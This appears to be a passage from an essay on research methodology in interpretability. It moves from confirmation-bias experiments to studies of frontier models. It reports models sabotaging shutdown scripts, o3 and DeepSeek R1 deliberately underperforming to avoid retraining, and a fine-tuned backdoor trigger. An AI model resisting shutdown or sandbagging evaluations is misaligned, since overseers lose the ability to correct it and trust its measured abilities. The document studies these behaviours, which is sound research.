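Advice to seek disproof assumes that people who do so are more likely to find the truth. Psychologists have tested this since 1960, when Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three, telling them each time whether the set fitted. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, tried sets like 8, 10, 12, heard that they fitted, and confidently announced the wrong rule. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one.

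Many psychologists took this as evidence of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that much of what is called confirmation bias is better described as a "positive test strategy", which means testing cases one expects to have the property in question. A positive test can refute a hypothesis. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", a student who tried 3, 5, 7 to confirm "numbers that go up by two" would have learned at once that the guess was wrong. Positive tests failed to refute the usual guess in Wason's task because that guess was narrower than the rule, so every set that fitted the guess also fitted the rule.

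Positive tests can even be the better way to find errors when the property is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a neuron is active on 50 of 1,000 sentences, and a researcher's description of it picks out 50 sentences, of which 25 activate it. A sentence that fits the description has a 50% chance of exposing the mistake by leaving the neuron inactive. A sentence that doesn't fit has only a 2.6% chance (25 in 950) of exposing it by activating the neuron. But if the description is "bicycles" and the neuron responds to all vehicles, no sentence about bicycles will reveal the problem, so the researcher has to test sentences about other vehicles, such as lorries.

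In 1978, Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney studied a task closer to real research. Participants fired particles in a simulated world on a computer screen and tried to work out the laws governing their motion. The experimenters taught some of them Platt's strong inference, including the importance of disproof, but this gave them no clear advantage. The world was so complicated that any early hypothesis was bound to be at least partly wrong, and people who threw one out at the first contrary result could lose a useful start. In 1980, Tweney and others improved performance on Wason's task by telling people that there were two rules to discover and that every set of numbers fitted one or the other. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* points out that people can solve the task without trying to disprove their hypotheses.

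Some psychologists conclude that people should confirm early and disconfirm late, which fits Nanda's view that a researcher who is still exploring can safely believe something false for a few days. The studies are weak evidence about researchers, though, because the subjects were mostly students solving artificial puzzles, and the experimenter's answers in Wason's task were never wrong. They support keeping a promising idea after one bad result more than they support delaying the test. A one-hour test is still worth running early, as long as the researcher treats a failure in the first week as a reason to revise the idea and look again. The stronger lesson is probably Chamberlin's, that people test an idea better when they have a specific rival idea in mind.

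### When to run the slow test

Quick tests work best on large effects. Suppose that overwriting a token reduces the share of replies that stay on topic from 55% to 50%. With 100 prompts in each condition, chance will often move the difference by seven percentage points in either direction, so the measured effect could easily have the wrong sign. An 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level would require about 1,600 prompts per condition. Twenty pairs of prompts are enough if the hypothesis predicts that replies about soup recipes will become replies about bicycle repair, but too few to detect a slight loss of detail.

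Haste also causes bugs, which can make a negative result much less informative. If there is a 30% chance that test A's code never overwrites anything, in which case the reply never changes, a positive result still raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.82. But a negative result lowers it only to 0.30, rather than the 0.11 it would reach with reliable code, and the expected information drops by about half. The researcher can check for this bug quickly by taking two prompts of the same length and overwriting the activations at every token in the prompt, which should turn the reply into one about bicycles. If it doesn't, the code is broken. When a language model wrote most of the code for an important experiment, Nanda recommends rewriting it by hand before publication.

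A slow test is also the better choice when the quick one would leave the decision unchanged. Nanda prefers fast experiments during exploration, when it is hard to tell which ones will be useful, but thinks a researcher in the distillation stage may know enough to run a long, conclusive one. By then, more quick tests usually add little. For example, a tenth swap on another pair of recipes won't help much if the remaining doubt is whether the result holds in larger models or on long conversations.

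## What happened when projects used such tests

Nanda also uses quick tests to select and train new researchers. To apply to his MATS stream, people spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem they choose. In his ideal application, the applicant identifies a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and teaches him something. He would much rather read a well-analysed negative result than a poorly supported positive one.

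The top 32 or so applicants enter a five-week online exploration phase. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) lists this phase again for February and March 2026. In the previous round, it ended with a two-week sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose about eight people, largely based on their sprints, for a 12-week research phase.

He also recommends sprints to beginners outside the programme. He advises them to review what they have learned after one or two weeks and switch projects unless the current one is going very well. This lets them drop a weak idea without having to refute it, though they presumably also drop some ideas that needed a third week. It's hard to know how much time the rule saves overall, since abandoned sprints rarely become papers.

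### Do models resist shutdown in order to survive?

One of the quickest and most disputed tests came from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind rather than from MATS. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that OpenAI's o3 and several other models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script while working through maths problems. One possible explanation was that the models had a drive to survive. A more mundane one was that they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't tell which instruction took priority.

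Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to distinguish between these explanations in a brief investigation, described in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They rebuilt Palisade's environment from its published transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it. The model uses a command to fetch maths problems one at a time, and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that the next use of the command will shut the machine down. If the model keeps fetching problems as instructed, it never gets to submit its answers.

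| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning of deletion and replacement by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

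Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to fetch another problem. A model that looked around the file system before letting the shutdown happen counted as resisting, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but in the others it often tried to submit its answers early or save them instead of sabotaging the script.

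The researchers chose their next step after reading the model's reasoning. When Gemini disobeyed despite the advance warning, it sometimes renamed the script or removed the script's permission to run, and its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. They therefore told it which instruction took precedence. They also told it to keep using the fetch command, because it sometimes did nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. They didn't measure the two changes separately, so some of the improvement may have come from the instruction about the fetch command.

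The last two versions separate the hypotheses best. A model with a strong survival drive should resist harder when it faces deletion, and it should still resist when the maths is finished. Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs. The researchers had developed the wording on Gemini, so the fact that it also worked on two models from another company suggests that it doesn't just suit one model. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate on any one of these versions is probably below 0.3%.

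The deletion test is less conclusive than it looks because the researchers added the warning only to the version in which compliance was already 100%, where a mild preference for survival could easily have gone unnoticed. The 84% version would have been more sensitive. Palisade had tried a similar test with less explicit instructions. When it told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional, so this isn't strong evidence for a survival drive either.

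In 89% of the runs where Gemini disobeyed despite the advance warning, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One reader objected that the warning had been clear enough, since a person taking a maths quiz who had been told to give up their pen if someone came for it wouldn't hide the pen. The researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison, because a player told that taking the key will end the game early may assume that this is the next puzzle.

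### Which survival hypothesis failed

A critic commenting on the Google DeepMind post argued that obeying a clear order doesn't show that a model lacks self-preserving reasoning. The model may have worked out that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal, then complied because explicit instructions currently carry more weight. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that would help with some goal.

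Nanda replied by distinguishing two claims. The narrow claim is that a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from completing its assigned task. The general claim is that training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the narrow claim and ordinary instruction-following explained everything in the experiment, so the results were no longer evidence for the general claim, though they didn't rule it out.

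The critic thought even the narrow version was dangerous, because almost any task is easier for a system that is still running. A model could therefore work out in every session that avoiding shutdown is useful, without having any lasting goal. Nanda was less worried, as long as developers can set a model's goals and limits in plain language and have it obey them. He conceded that a general instruction to follow the user's intent probably wouldn't have stopped the resistance here. They disagreed about how far written instructions can control future models, and no experiment on one maths environment could have settled that.

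A Palisade researcher later wrote that Palisade had never attributed the behaviour to an overall survival drive, and that he and Nanda agreed it came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. By his account, Google DeepMind had refuted a hypothesis that Palisade didn't hold. But Palisade had discussed survival as a possible motive, so the hypothesis was worth testing.

He also pointed out that, with so many possible prompts, someone can find one that removes almost any behaviour. This weakens the evidence from the clarified instructions, especially if it took many attempts to find wording that worked. The control with the later shutdown is less vulnerable to this objection, because it kept the original instructions and changed only the timing.

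Palisade's own clarified prompts had reduced resistance without eliminating it, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind tried them in its environment. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) then reported more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Clearer instructions made a difference, but some models still interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

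The Google DeepMind experiment therefore counts strongly against the version of the survival hypothesis in which these three models have a drive strong enough to override a clear order, or to make them resist shutdown when no task is at stake. It does not rule out a weak preference for survival, and it supports the idea that models avoid shutdown in order to finish a task. Unclear instructions cannot easily explain every model's behaviour either. An order not to interfere may leave some doubt about whether it outranks the task, but a 97% rate of interference suggests a strong drive to finish the task.

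### When changing one thing misleads

Gerson and Aditya, two MATS fellows under Rajamanoharan and Nanda, have since applied the same approach to other suspicious behaviour. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (March 2026) uses the shutdown study as an example of an environment whose unclear instructions make it hard to learn about motives. They had built more than 20 environments of their own and found such flaws easy to overlook.

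One of their environments gives a model an arithmetic test and a file describing the consequences. According to the file, if the model scores above 50%, the developers will retrain it to remove its knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1 could score close to 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 59% of runs. It might have been protecting itself or thought the user wanted a low score. In its reasoning, it often quoted a sentence in the prompt about determining "whether you can be deployed" and concluded that its job was to underperform.

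Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and moved the consequences into a changelog. The new text indicated that the developers hadn't meant models to see the policy during the test, but that it still applied. The threat was therefore the same, but the user no longer seemed to be asking for a low score. R1's rate of underperformance fell to 4.2% with this change and to 6.5% with another set of clarifications. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero. The fellows concluded that confusion entirely explained the behaviour of both models.

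The fellows' conclusion was too strong for o3. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of the model produced results from many other versions of the prompt, including some without the sentence about deployment. In many of these versions, o3 still underperformed when a high score would lead to retraining or non-deployment, but not when it would lead to an unrelated consequence. The fellows accepted that the results answered their objection and said they regretted the wording of their conclusion.

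A simpler edit could have misled them in the opposite direction. When they only told R1 that the goal was an accurate picture of its maximum ability, it still underperformed in 35% of runs, because it gave more weight to the file in its reasoning. Someone who stopped there might have rejected the confusion hypothesis, even though the edit had not removed the confusion.

*Why Did My Model Do That?* by Aditya and Gerson describes another kind of misleading negative result. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company based in Myanmar. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority, and in 65% of runs the model added a warning for the investors. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%, a difference small enough to be chance. But after they had removed several other reasons for concern, the same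 change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. If a model has several sufficient reasons to do something, removing one may have no visible effect.

Changing the recipient gave a clearer answer. If the model simply objected to the surveillance, it should have disclosed it to everyone at similar rates. Instead, it disclosed it in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 11% to landlords. The rate for a regulator was only 23%, which also counts against the idea that the model mainly wanted to hold the company accountable.

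### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

Researchers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by indirect measures, such as how accurately they rebuild a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a MATS project, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for a practical benefit, which a flawed autoencoder would be less likely to show. If the latents match concepts the model uses, a probe built from a few of them should need less data than one trained on raw activations, and should work better when the data is bad.

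The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and made them harder in four ways. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much more common than the other, mislabelled up to half the examples, or tested the probes on a different kind of text. They expected sparse autoencoders to help most under these conditions, so a failure there would be informative.

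To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new examples. They asked whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose one of the added probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding them didn't produce a meaningful improvement when data was scarce or answers were unbalanced either. Validation data is unreliable when labels are wrong or the text changes, so in those cases they compared a sparse-autoencoder probe directly with ordinary logistic regression. The sparse-autoencoder probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on the new text.

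In one case, a latent that seemed to represent living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes that read every token of a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks. Their sparse-autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time when only the sparse-autoencoder probes read every token, compared with 2.2% when both kinds read only the last. When the ordinary probes read every token too, the figure fell from 19.6% to 8.7%.

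The results are strong evidence that the sparse autoencoders of the time offered no general advantage for probing. They are weaker evidence about whether the latents are real concepts, since that inference assumes that knowing the right concepts would help a probe considerably. Kantamneni and colleagues admit that even a perfect set might help only a little. They also found one encouraging exception in a well-known grammar dataset. About a quarter of its labels appeared to be wrong, and on those sentences a single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Nanda later wrote that sparse autoencoders hadn't been the breakthrough he had hoped for, and advised against projects whose only motivation is to try them on another task.

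### Can one vector explain a surprising ability?

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a project partly done at MATS, studied how fine-tuned models can state things that their training data never does. For example, a model fine-tuned on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities can sometimes name the city, and a model fine-tuned to choose risky options can describe itself as risky. The paper tested the hypothesis that fine-tuning adds one constant vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards a concept it already has, such as risk. This would be a simpler explanation than the model piecing together facts scattered through its training data.

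The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They put the addition in a single layer, where it could have changed the activations along up to 64 independent directions, depending on the text. If the hypothesis was right, the addition would use only one. They recorded the change at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared every pair of changes. Almost all the changes lay along the same line, with an absolute cosine similarity close to 1.

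The hypothesis could have failed this quick test, but passing it didn't establish that the vector was constant. Cosine similarity ignores length, and taking the absolute value hides whether two vectors point in opposite directions, so LoRA could still have pushed strongly on some tokens and weakly or backwards on others. The researchers therefore extracted the shared direction and added it to the original model at a fixed strength. On a task that involved identifying an unnamed mathematical function, the fixed vector matched LoRA in some early layers but gave less consistent results and generalised less well. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later reused this extraction method.

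Vectors that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch did better, matching or beating LoRA on every task except one involving a backdoor. In the city and function tasks, however, the team added the vector only where the code name appeared, so the change was constant in a limited sense.

The backdoor task looked like the best chance to refute the hypothesis, because the model had to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Adding the same vector every time produced both behaviours, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the kind used in training. The vector seems to change which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that the model picks up a signal from the trigger when there is one. When the researchers restored the original attention queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The expectation that the task would refute the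 hypothesis had depended on the false auxiliary assumption that a constant change inside the model can't produce behaviour that varies with the prompt.

The task still couldn't show whether a constant vector is enough for all out-of-context reasoning, because neither LoRA nor the vector taught the model to report that it had a backdoor. The learned vectors for cities had very little in common with the difference between the activations for a city's real name and those for its code name, so the researchers had to give up the obvious guess that the two would be similar. Separate training runs also produced considerably different vectors.

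Their explanation is also best supported for additions to a single layer. When they applied LoRA to every layer, the model learned the city and function training tasks but showed almost no out-of-context reasoning, so those tasks gave them no such ability to explain in the fully adapted model.
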